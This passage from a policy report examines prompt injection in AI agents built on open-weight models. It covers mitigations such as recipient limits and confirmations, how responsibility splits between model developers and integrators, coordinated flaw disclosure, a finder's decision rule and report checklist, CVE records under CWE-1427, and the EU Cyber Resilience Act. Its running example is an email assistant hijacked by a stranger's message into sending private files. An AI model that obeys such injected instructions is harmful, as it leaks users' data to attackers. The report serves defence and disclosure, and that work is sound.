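| Let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders | Integrator | Messages from a trusted sender whose account has been stolen |
| Let it send mail only to approved recipients | Integrator | Misleading summaries, and harmful messages to approved recipients |
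| Show the user the recipient and the text before sending | Integrator, with the user | Users who approve without reading |
| Stop replies from loading images from outside addresses | Integrator | Leaks through the sending tool |

The limit on recipients would have kept the forecast from reaching the stranger even if the model had followed all the instructions in the email. It also works with any model, including one that the developer no longer maintains. The Frontier Model Forum suggests this limit for a very similar attack, along with restricting which senders or parts of the inbox the agent can read, but acknowledges that such restrictions make an agent less useful. A sales assistant, for example, needs to write to new customers, so its integrator would probably have to rely on confirmations instead.

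Confirmations only help if users pay attention to them. The Forum warns that people may click through them, which creates an illusion of oversight. An integrator can reduce the number of requests by asking only when the assistant writes to a new address or attaches a file. The integrator should also generate the confirmation from the tool call, because a hijacked model could describe the message misleadingly.

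Most of the fixes are the integrator's responsibility, but the developer's work also matters. Rules about recipients don't keep false statements out of the summary, and an integrator can't write a policy for every way a false statement might mislead a user. Preventing such statements depends heavily on how well the model separates instructions from data.

### Who should be responsible

The argument for holding the developer responsible starts with the fact that the developer trained the model, which fails to distinguish a stranger's instructions from the user's. A small company that downloads a model may have no one who can retrain it or measure how easily it is hijacked. If the developer improves the model once, every integrator who adopts the new release benefits, and thousands of them don't have to solve the same problem separately. The Claude models' success in the contest and the improvement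 in OpenAI's own tests suggest that developers can do a lot when they make this a priority.

The contest also produced evidence that the weakness is widespread. Dziemian and colleagues found that one attack template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. That is hard to blame on any one product's design. Yet the organisers take it as a reason for more system-level defences, because training had not removed the weakness from any of the models they tested.

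One reason to hold the integrator responsible is that it chose the tools that determine how much damage a hijacking can do. The same hijacking may spoil a summary in one product and empty a mailbox in another. The integrator is also the only party that can protect the running product without waiting for a new release. The developer of an open model may not know that the product exists. Even a careful developer can't promise that the model will never obey an injection, as the 90% in the white-box test shows. An integrator that gives an agent access to private data and a way to send it out is therefore taking a known risk.

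Integrators can reply that they need information to manage that risk. A developer who advertises a model for use in agents but publishes no hijacking results leaves them to discover the weakness themselves. Developers can reply that any results they publish are for the model before the integrator adds tools or trains it further. Both replies are reasonable, and they support a duty on developers to publish the results with the exact template and settings, so that integrators can repeat the tests on their own products.

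The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls agent security a shared responsibility of developers, deployers, tool providers, third parties and users. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) assigns it to AI labs, deployers and security researchers, and argues that users can't protect themselves from an attack they can't see. Dziemian's company, Gray Swan, sells testing and monitoring to AI labs and deployers, but his point about users is sound because a hijacked agent's reply can conceal the attack.

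Shared responsibility can also lead to nobody acting, so it helps to assign each failure to the party that could have prevented it with reasonable effort. Leaving legal duties aside, the integrator should answer for an agent that could send private files to any address without approval. The host should answer for a template error that gives tool results the user's authority. The developer should answer for releasing a model for agents without testing it against adaptive attacks, or for making misleading claims about its resistance.

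A flaw in a derivative model is harder to trace, because it may come from the integrator's own training or from the parent model the developer released. Running the same attacks on the public parent and the derivative would usually show which, but only the integrator, or someone it trusts with the weights, can run them directly on the derivative.

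## Whom should a finder tell, and what should the report say?

A finder is anyone outside the responsible companies who discovers a flaw, such as a security researcher or an observant user. Someone who learns that a stranger's email can hijack an assistant usually can't retrain the model or restrict the assistant's tools, so someone else has to fix the flaw. The established procedure in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes it on an agreed timetable.

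### How coordinated disclosure works for ordinary software

The finder writes privately to the company that makes the software and explains how to reproduce the flaw. The company confirms the report, works out which versions have the flaw and releases an update, and then the finder publishes. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn about the flaw, and a deadline for publication discourages the company from ignoring the report.

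In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) describe how researchers at Google found a way to make ChatGPT reveal training data, told OpenAI, and published after the standard 90 days. Following this procedure shows the finder's good faith, which helps avoid legal conflict.

When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact them all. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). CERT/CC receives reports, arranges fixes among the affected companies and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out.

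### Why open models strain the procedure

With ordinary software, the company that receives the report can usually send an update to everyone running the flawed version. The developer of an open model has no way to update every copy, and the finder may know of only one affected product when there are dozens.

Models also behave differently from run to run. Cattell and colleagues note that a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, and that everyone expects it to make some mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable.

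A single injection attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the flaw is. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time and the developer tries it ten times. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the developer might then close the report as irreproducible. Confirming a fix is just as hard. If a change only halves the success rate to 5%, a test of 20 runs will still show no successful attacks about 36% of the time.

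Open weights make a reported flaw easier to reproduce. Cattell and colleagues note that companies can change a hosted model without visibly changing its version, and outsiders can then no longer reproduce the flaw. A published set of weights stays the same, so the finder, the developer and an integrator can all run the same test on identical copies, even years later.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

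Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. In the launch post, Cursor presented the model as its own and didn't mention having built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

Cursor acknowledged within two days that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi model. Users had spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees who examined the model. "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog," said Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had the right to use Kimi through a commercial partnership with the host Fireworks AI.

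The dispute was about credit and openness, not a security flaw, but it shows how little a finder can know. Someone who found an injection against Kimi K2.5 on launch day would have had no reason to warn Cursor, which reportedly had more than a million daily users, and someone who found one in Composer 2 would have had no reason to warn Moonshot.

Moonshot couldn't have listed all the affected products either. Anyone can download the weights, and if The Decoder's account is right, some of Moonshot's own staff had to investigate a product that used the model under licence. As a host, Fireworks knows which customers use which model, so it could forward a warning to them without revealing their names. Nobody has such a list of the integrators that run the weights on their own servers.

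Even a complete list of products built on Kimi K2.5 could include some that don't share the flaw. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, and that its benchmark results differed from Kimi's because of Cursor's own training. An injection that works on Kimi K2.5 might fail on Composer 2, or the reverse, and someone would have to test both to find out.

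Composer 2 was also an easy case because it was a prominent product that curious people examined immediately. An assistant that a company builds for its own staff may never get that attention.

### What counts as a flaw

Cattell and colleagues propose adapting the procedure to AI under the name Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's documented intent and scope. The developer would publish an extended model card describing the model's purpose and the known problems the developer can't or won't fix in the next year. A finder would then submit sample inputs and outputs that contradict the card. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel.

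The panel is meant mainly for disputes about bias and ethics, where a finder's examples may be unrepresentative and the two sides may disagree about what is fair. Injections are usually easier to judge, because a log of tool calls shows whether the agent sent the file to the attacker. A panel might still help when a developer and an integrator blame each other, although the proposal covers only disputes between a finder and a vendor.

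The model card is less suited to open models. One sample statement in the proposal describes a language model with no protections and puts prompt injections out of scope. A developer could publish that statement with its model's weights and reject every injection report. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that releasing a base model for others to build on, as Mistral did, excludes many flaws in this way.

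Two other parts of the proposal limit the problem. A complete product gets its own card, so the developer of an email assistant can use that card to promise protection that the model's developer disclaims. A "common use" clause also brings widespread uses into scope, even if the model's developer never planned for them. Many companies build agents on open models, so a developer bound by that clause would struggle to justify excluding prompt injection.

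The proposal also includes automatic verification, which suits prompt injection well. The recipient keeps the finder's samples and reruns them regularly, because a flaw fixed in one release can come back in the next. An integrator could rerun the same samples whenever it changes its model, template or training.

### Protecting the finder

Thirty-four researchers called in March 2025 for standard flaw reports, legal protection for finders and a central body to distribute reports, as Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Companies' terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which can deter honest research. The researchers therefore ask companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow published rules for testing.

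For flaws in products built on open models, this protection matters more for the product than for the weights. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek released R1's weights under the permissive MIT licence, but the terms of its hosted service forbid attempts to circumvent its security settings. Testing somebody's live assistant without permission is riskier than testing a private copy, which doesn't involve using that service.

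Many integrators don't give that permission. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Only 18% of the companies mention AI flaws, and model providers are much more likely to do so than companies that sell AI applications. Of the policies that mention AI flaws, 67% offer some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the other policies.

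Confidentiality agreements can also restrict whom a finder may tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe jailbreak bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that forbid participants to discuss their findings without consent. They propose that developers first narrow these agreements, publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and share jailbreak data with each other. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive and grade reports, notify all affected developers at once and coordinate publication.

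The scheme is for jailbreaks of frontier models. It relies on developers usually being able to fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, which is a reasonable assumption for closed models but not for downloaded weights. Shared grading would also work less well for prompt injection, because the harm depends on the product's tools as well as the model.

But the proposed limits on confidentiality would be especially valuable for products built on open models. A finder who signs an integrator's agreement may be unable to warn the model's developer, who then can't warn anyone else who uses the model. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly lets participants report the same finding to other affected companies, and integrators could copy that term.

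### Getting one report to many companies

The 2025 call proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, a central body that would pass each report to the developers, hosts and application companies concerned, and later to the public. This would suit injection flaws in third-party products well. But Longpre and Appel concede that companies often put models into products without the public knowing, which makes it difficult to list everyone who needs a report. On the day Composer 2 launched, for example, a central body would have known no more about it than any other outsider.

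Part of this system now exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a free online form that produces one standard report and suggests whom to send it to, based on the model the finder names. The form launched in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). It connects to CERT/CC, among other organisations. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC experts will review these reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with developers, vendors and integrators.

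Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuned models. A finder can use the form to send a report about Kimi K2.5 to its developer, but how to find the products built on Kimi remains unsolved.

CERT/CC coordinated a similar case involving two jailbreaks that worked on several AI services with almost the same wording, and published a note on them in April 2025. One of the jailbreaks affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and various companies changed their services in response. The note mainly lists vendors rather than specific products, and those vendors are large companies that are easy to identify. Reaching hundreds of small integrators would be much harder.

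### Where the main developers accept reports

Model providers are easier to contact than AI companies in general. Piao and colleagues found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies in their sample, but at only 8% of model providers. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, 10 accepted reports about it. Of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks, 3 accepted reports about them.

Policies that described AI flaws by their effect, such as access to another customer's data, accepted them 91% of the time. A finder should therefore begin with what the attacker can do to a victim and then mention the technique. Another reason to do so is that DeepSeek, in its reply to CERT/CC, dismissed apparently leaked system details as the model's inventions and classed the finding as a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability. Evidence that leaked data is real, or that a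 tool call ran, makes a report harder to dismiss this way.

The table covers eight developers of open-weight models. Some of the evidence is from 2024, so a finder should check the developer's current security page before sending a report.

| Developer | Evidence of a reporting route | Is injection in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public bounty programmes for safety and security | Yes, if a third party's text hijacks one of OpenAI's agent products at least half the time |
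| Google | Reward programme for AI vulnerabilities | Partly, but accounts of the rules differ |
| Meta | Bounty programme that covers AI products | Unclear; jailbreaks are out of scope |
| DeepSeek | Contact form in its app (2024); reply to CERT/CC (2025) | No clear rule, but it fixed a reported injection in 2024 |
| Mistral | Direct contact from researchers (2024) | No clear rule, but it fixed a reported injection in 2024 |
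| Z.ai | Reply from its ChatGLM team after several attempts (2024) | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Not established | Not established |
| Moonshot | Not established | Not established |

A company marked "Not established" may still have a channel. Longpre and colleagues' survey of 12 reporting systems included forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but none from the other developers in the table.

SecurityWeek reports that Google's rules exclude prompt injections, but Longpre and colleagues write that Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts reports of three, sending only content violations elsewhere. The two accounts may use the term "prompt injection" differently, which is another reason for a report to describe the attack's effect.

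When Johann Rehberger discovered an injection that could take over a DeepSeek user's account, he found no dedicated option for security reports (*DeepSeek AI*, 2024). He used the app's general contact form, and DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after they had exchanged a few messages. That worked well, but DeepSeek ran the affected product itself, as did Mistral and the ChatGLM team in the cases reported to them.

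OpenAI's and Google's rules also cover the companies' own systems. OpenAI's announcement mentions its browser and ChatGPT Agent but not the gpt-oss models, so it is unclear whether a flaw in someone else's product built on gpt-oss would qualify. The 50% threshold would also exclude some serious attacks. For example, an injection that works 30% of the time and reaches 100 similar assistants would hijack about 30 of them. However, OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

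An integrator may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI flaws when Piao and colleagues examined it, but the company had already fixed an injection flaw that let attackers run code through its agent. It made that fix before Composer 2 existed.

### A rule for choosing whom to tell

These proposals don't give a finder a simple way to choose between the integrator and the developer. The following rule is inferred from the evidence on who can fix what, and isn't an established standard. The finder tries to reproduce the failure both on the bare model and in the product, then tells whoever controls the part that failed.

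The finder tests the bare model by running the public weights with the developer's template and recommended settings, simulating tools like the product's, and placing the injection in a tool result. They test the product with their own account and invented data, following the integrator's rules.

| Result on the bare model | Result in the product | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Attack works | Attack works | Integrator and developer |
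| Attack fails | Attack works | Integrator, and the host if its software seems to be the cause |
| Attack works | Attack fails | Developer |
| Finder can't test it, or doesn't know the model | Attack works | Integrator, with a request to forward the report |

If the attack works in both places and needs only the standard template and common tools, it probably threatens other products as well. In that case, the finder should also tell a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and hosts that serve the model could alert their customers.

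Suppose instead that the attack works in 14 of 40 runs in the product and in none of 40 on the bare model. The true rate on the bare model could still be as high as about 9%, using a 95% interval, but the gap is too large to be chance. The cause is probably something the product adds, such as the integrator's training, its system prompt or a template error. If the finder can get the same model from a second host and the attack fails there, the first host's software becomes the most likely cause.

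If an attack works on the bare model but not in the product, a filter in the product may have blocked it. Other products built on the model may not have that filter, so the finder should still tell the model's developer. This doesn't apply to a refusal bypassed on a private copy of the model.

Before 21 March, the last row of the table would have applied to anyone who found a flaw in Composer 2. Piao and colleagues recommend that application companies either forward relevant reports to the model's provider or name the models they depend on and direct finders to those providers. Forwarding is the better option for a company that doesn't want to name its model.

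The rule is hard for finders to follow. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could already take a day or more, and few individuals own the hardware needed to run the largest open models. Renting the model from a host is cheaper, but the host's template and filters may affect the result. A finder who can't test the bare model should still report the flaw to the integrator, which knows exactly which weights it runs and can do the comparison itself.

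Some companies won't answer a report. Barton-Cooper says he wrote to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated reply. A finder who gets no answer can take the report to a coordinator instead of publishing it.

### What to put in the report

Finders want report forms to be short, but recipients want details. Longpre and colleagues surveyed forms that ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that reports need to include the model, its version, how the finder accessed it and the finder's location, but most forms record only the model's name.

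The list below adapts these proposals to prompt injection in products built on open models. Its entries on templates, settings and tools are inferences from the experiments on such models, not published requirements.

- The exact model and version, including whether it is a derivative or a compressed copy. If the finder is guessing which model the product uses, the report should say so.
- The chat template, and where the software places tool results, since a model may ignore words there that it would obey in a user's turn.
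- The host or other access route, with the date and time of each test, because a hosted product can change without notice.
- The settings, such as the level of reasoning, the degree of randomness and the system prompt if the finder knows it. The level of reasoning made a large difference in the tests of attention gates.
- The agent's tools and permissions, including what it can read, where it can send data and whether it asked the user for approval.
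- The number of successes and attempts, for the product and the bare model separately, and what counted as a success.
- The harm to a real user or company, supported by a record of the tool calls.
- Who else knows, and whether anything is already public. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this is critical for deciding what to handle first, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask about it.

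The success rate needs the most care. If an attack works in 9 of 20 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%, so that result doesn't show whether the attack meets OpenAI's 50% threshold. Reporting both the number of successes and the total number of runs lets the recipient see how uncertain the rate is.

A finder who tries many wordings and reports the best one will also tend to exaggerate how often the attack works. If 200 wordings each work 10% of the time and the finder tries each one five times, there is about an 82% chance that at least one will succeed three or more times, and so appear to work at least 60% of the time. The finder can avoid this by choosing a wording, then running it again from scratch and counting only the new runs. CAISI took a similar precaution with GLM-5.2.

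The finder should send the attack text privately to the people who will run the tests, because they need it to reproduce the failure. How much of it to publish is a separate decision. The rest of the report can be the same for everyone, but the opening should focus on what each reader can change. For the email assistant, the integrator first needs to know that a stranger can make it send out private files, and that limiting whom it can email would prevent this. The model's developer needs the attack's success rate on the bare model and the template that produced it.

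## What do vulnerability registers and European law require?

When someone reports a flaw privately, only the companies they contact learn about it. Other integrators that use the same model need a way to look it up. Public registers provide this for ordinary software, and European law now places duties on companies that sell vulnerable products.

### CVE and CWE

The best-known register is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE). Each record gives one flaw an identifier and names the affected product and versions. CVE-2025-32711, for example, identifies the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed prompt injection by email. Customers can use a record to check whether they run an affected version and whether a fix exists.

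MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the CVE list with support from the US government. Software vendors, security firms and other organisations assign the identifiers, each within its own scope. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026), 502 organisations took part at the end of March 2026, and the list passed 300,000 records in 2025.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies types of flaw, whereas a CVE identifier refers to a flaw in a particular product. Prompt injection is listed as CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The entry describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell user input from the developer's directives. The weakness can arise at several stages, including application design, model integration and model training.

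### Should a model have its own CVE?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never have their own CVEs. CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that most proposed model CVEs do not describe such a weakness in the model itself. Some concern bugs in the software that loads or serves the model, and others concern tampered weights or data, which companies should catch by checking where their files come from. The rest describe statistical behaviour common to all models, such as memorising training data or giving way to hostile input.

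NVIDIA compares this last group to SQL injection, an attack in which an outsider inserts commands into a database query. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed the query on without cleaning it. NVIDIA argues that a manipulated model is likewise performing inference as designed, and that any CVE should go to the application that failed to control access or detect the hostile input.

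NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE. Did the model fail at its intended function in a way that broke a security guarantee? Is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it? NVIDIA expects both answers to be no in almost all cases. It makes an exception for models that an attacker has poisoned in training, because the poisoned weights are a distinct file that people can track. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to steal credentials would fit this exception.

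The comparison with SQL is imperfect because a programmer can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database its commands and data separately. Language models offer no such separation, so an integrator can't rule out prompt injection. NVIDIA's argument is stronger on damage, since the integrator decides what a hijacked agent can reach.

The answer to the second question can also be yes. All models are susceptible to injection, but the reruns of the contest attacks showed that some are far more susceptible than others. An integrator that learned its model was among the worst could switch to a better one.

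The best argument for model CVEs is that they would let people trace a flaw across products. Suppose 40 companies have built products on a popular open model, and an attack hijacks agents that run on it. A researcher tests two of the products, and each gets its own CVE. Nothing in the two records connects them to the other 38 products, so the makers of those products see only flaws in other companies' software. If the model's flaw had its own identifier, all 40 companies could search for it and test their products.

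NVIDIA can reply that the CVE list is for tracking discrete, fixable weaknesses. A record of a model's susceptibility to injection would apply to every model and would never be resolved. A useful record would need to specify the attack, the exact weights, the chat template and a measured success rate, and someone would have to decide how high that rate must be to qualify. These difficulties don't rule out identifiers for attacks that reliably hijack a particular release under its standard template. General susceptibility fits better in published test results.

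NVIDIA also has an interest in the outcome, because it publishes open models, including the Nemotron family, and would receive some of the model CVEs it argues against. But it also makes frameworks, so it would still receive some CVEs under its proposal.

### The records under CWE-1427

In practice, the records mostly follow NVIDIA's approach. By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records cited CWE-1427. The table shows the six most recent.

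| Software | Where the injected text comes from | What the attacker can achieve | Release with a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpsTree REMS | A logged-in user's chat message | Reveal the system prompt | None listed |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix | Files that the agent loads | Run commands | 2.53.0 |
| Vikunja veans | Project titles or tasks that a project member writes | Alter a developer's files or run commands | 2.7.1 |
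| Amazon's Strands Agents Tools | A crafted prompt | Obtain passwords and keys | 0.8.6 |
| Vibe-Trading | Documents or web pages | Run commands with full control of the system | 0.1.7 |
| LangAlpha | Web pages | Run code and steal stored secrets | None listed |

All six records list an application or agent tool as the affected product, not a model. Even the DeepSeek-Reasonix record lists versions of the agent, published by a developer called esengine, rather than versions of any DeepSeek model.

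Several of these flaws support NVIDIA's argument. Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha let the agent run commands without a list of permitted commands or a request for approval. veans inserted project titles directly into the agent's authoritative instructions, so even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would have obeyed any instruction in a title. In each case the maker could fix the software without changing the model's weights, and switching models would have left the faulty design in place.

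An integrator can't tell from the descriptions how much the choice of model matters. An attack on Vibe-Trading might succeed nearly every time with one model and rarely with another. The records also include flaws that some companies would reject. Microsoft treats system prompt extraction as out of scope, but the same problem in REMS received a CVE and a medium severity score.

The 29 records undercount prompt injection flaws, because a search by CWE number alone misses some. Under the guidance for CWE-1427, indirect injection may belong under a different number, since the underlying mistake may be trusting the wrong source. The organisation that assigned the Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha identifiers used CWE-1427 for both flaws, although it describes them as indirect injection.

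Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% of the records, roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of those described traditional flaws in the software that AI products depend on. Only 0.52% of the total, about 670 records, involved attacks on AI behaviour, a category that includes more than prompt injection.

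These shares don't show that attacks on AI behaviour are rare. A flaw gets a record only if someone finds it, reports it and persuades an authorised organisation that it qualifies. A register that mostly leaves out models will also contain few model flaws. Maugeri found that such disclosures increased from 2024, and recommends more detailed records. The classification is also uncertain, because AI agents did it and some records contain little detail.

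### Stating whether an upstream flaw affects a product

Software makers already struggle to trace which products a flaw in an ordinary component affects. When a widely used library has a flaw, some products that include it are vulnerable and others aren't, depending on how they use it. Customers then have to ask every supplier whether its products are vulnerable.

In April 2026, the CVE Program began a pilot that lets suppliers state in a library's CVE record whether the flaw affects their products. The supplier adds a block of data that identifies its product, the upstream component and the relationship between them. By early May, Cisco, HeroDevs, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and Siemens could add such statements. The programme planned to run the pilot until July and review it in August.

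The same format would suit open models. If an injection flaw in a model had a CVE, one integrator could state that the flaw affected its assistant, and another could state that a limit on recipients prevented data theft. But a supplier can only add a statement to an existing upstream record, so integrators couldn't do this if flaws in models don't get CVEs.

Two other limits would remain. The pilot was open only to suppliers that assign CVE identifiers themselves, which excludes most small integrators. A statement also reveals which component a product uses, so a company that keeps its model secret, as Cursor at first did with Kimi, would have a reason not to make one.

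### The Cyber Resilience Act

Taking part in the CVE programme is voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), is law. The Act sets security duties for companies that supply connected hardware and software on the EU market. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, which for an AI product will usually be the integrator that sells it under its own name.

The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding, though the authorities that enforce the Act will probably follow it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Law firms' articles help explain the guidance, but anything they add to it is opinion.

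Many AI products fall outside the Act. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which summarises the final guidance, the Act applies to software that runs on the user's side, such as a phone app or browser extension. It doesn't apply to remote software that users reach only through a browser, unless that software supports another product's functions. An email assistant would therefore be covered if sold as an app, but not if offered only as a website. An assistant that a company builds only for its own staff probably isn't covered either, because nobody supplies it on the market.

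If a covered app relies on a server that its maker developed, the server counts as part of the product. The Act excludes cloud services that others design and develop outside the manufacturer's responsibility. An integrator that runs an open model on its own server therefore has more reason to treat the model as part of its product than one that rents the model from a host, but the Act doesn't mention either arrangement.

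### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

The first major duty took effect on 11 September 2026. Article 14 of the Act, the European Union's *Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), requires a manufacturer to report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product once it becomes aware of it. The report goes through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and file a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users. The platform opened on the day the duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

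A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a flaw found by a good-faith researcher doesn't qualify if there is no sign of an earlier attack. A researcher who hijacks an assistant using their own account and invented data therefore doesn't trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline, and neither does a poor benchmark score. Manufacturers can still report such flaws voluntarily.

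Suppose the email assistant is an app, and a user complains that it sent a profit forecast to a stranger. The integrator checks the log of tool calls and finds that an outside email caused the assistant to send it. Under the Commission's guidance, the reporting period starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer reasonable certainty, so the integrator would then have 24 hours to send its warning.

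The Cyber Resilience Act sets no fixed deadline for repairing a flaw, but it requires manufacturers to act without delay. Garberding (2026), in *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?*, estimates that a company can add filters within hours and train a model further within days, while full retraining takes weeks or months. In her assessment, filters treat only the symptoms and further training only reduces the risk.

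The reporting duty can apply even if the flaw is in a component that another company made. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance limits this to flaws that can be, and have been, exploited in the manufacturer's own product. The European Commission's January 2026 version of the FAQ was less explicit about where the attack had to happen. Under the final guidance, an attack on one product built on an open model doesn't oblige every other company using that model to file a report.

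Several other duties begin later. In the table, a product's release date is the date when its maker first offered it in the EU.

| Duty | Start date | Products released before 11 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and inform affected users | 11 September 2026 | Included |
| Check third-party components before using them | 11 December 2027 | Excluded unless the product later changes substantially |
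| Handle vulnerabilities during the support period, normally at least five years | 11 December 2027 | Excluded unless the product later changes substantially |
| Tell a component's maker or maintainer about a vulnerability in it | 11 December 2027 | Excluded unless the product later changes substantially |

The reporting duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes. But a manufacturer that knew of an attack before 11 September 2026 doesn't have to report it.

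The last duty in the table, from Article 13(6), is the one that would require integrators to inform model developers, and it applies from December 2027. Until then, an integrator may have to report an attack to the authorities within a day but have no duty under the Act to tell the developer whose model was exploited. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a disclosure policy and a contact point for vulnerability reports. This could fill a gap, since many AI companies have no public reporting channel.

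The law firm CMS puts the maximum penalty for breaches at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

### Do model weights count as a component?

The Act refers to "software or hardware components". Weights aren't hardware, so they count as a component only if they are software. The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code.

The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explained that computer code generally means machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language. Read literally, this excludes weights, which are numbers that other software loads and uses in calculations.

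Some commentators take a broader view. BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's obligations* (2026) interprets "software" as any code that enables orders to be given to a computer, though that leaves open whether weights are code. Garberding treats AI systems as products under the Act and includes weights among the parts a manufacturer should list. CMS assumes that the duty to check third-party components applies to open models. These are opinions, but they fit the Act's purpose, since it would be odd to require an integrator to check a small logging library but not the model that decides whom the agent emails.

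Developers also rarely publish weights alone. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss with a library that applies the chat template. That library is software by any definition, so a flaw in it could be a component vulnerability even if a flaw in the weights were not.

The duty to handle vulnerabilities applies to the whole product, so an integrator that makes a covered email assistant must deal with an injection flaw wherever it originates, even if model weights don't count as software. How weights are classified mainly affects whether the integrator must check the model beforehand and report flaws to its developer.

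It also affects the software bill of materials, a list of a product's components that the Act requires manufacturers to draw up. CMS presumes that manufacturers will need a similar list for AI models. Garberding shows an extract from an automatically generated list for Llama 3.1. The tool clearly got the names of the training datasets wrong, listing them as "for" and "an", but it recorded the model's name, exact version and licence, which is enough to match a product to a flaw in its model.

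Such lists may not help an outside finder. The European Union allows authorities to request them for certain categories of product, to see how far Europe depends on particular components. But the authorities share the results only in anonymous, combined form to protect confidentiality. The results might show that many products use Kimi without identifying them.

### Is susceptibility to injection a vulnerability?

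The European Union's definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This is broader than the CVE policy that NVIDIA relies on. The word "susceptibility" describes prompt injection well. If a stranger's email can make a product send out private files, the product almost certainly has a vulnerability under the Act. No court has confirmed this reading for AI agents, but it follows closely from the text.

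It is less clear whether the model itself has a vulnerability. The European Commission's draft requires manufacturers to report a flaw upstream only if it exists in the component itself, and exempts flaws that result from combining the component with other code. CMS treats indirect prompt injection as exempt when an integrator uses a commercial provider's model, because the vulnerability typically arises from the integration. NVIDIA's argument leads to the same result for open models. If CMS and NVIDIA are right, Article 13(6) would seldom require an integrator to tell the model's developer about a prompt injection flaw.

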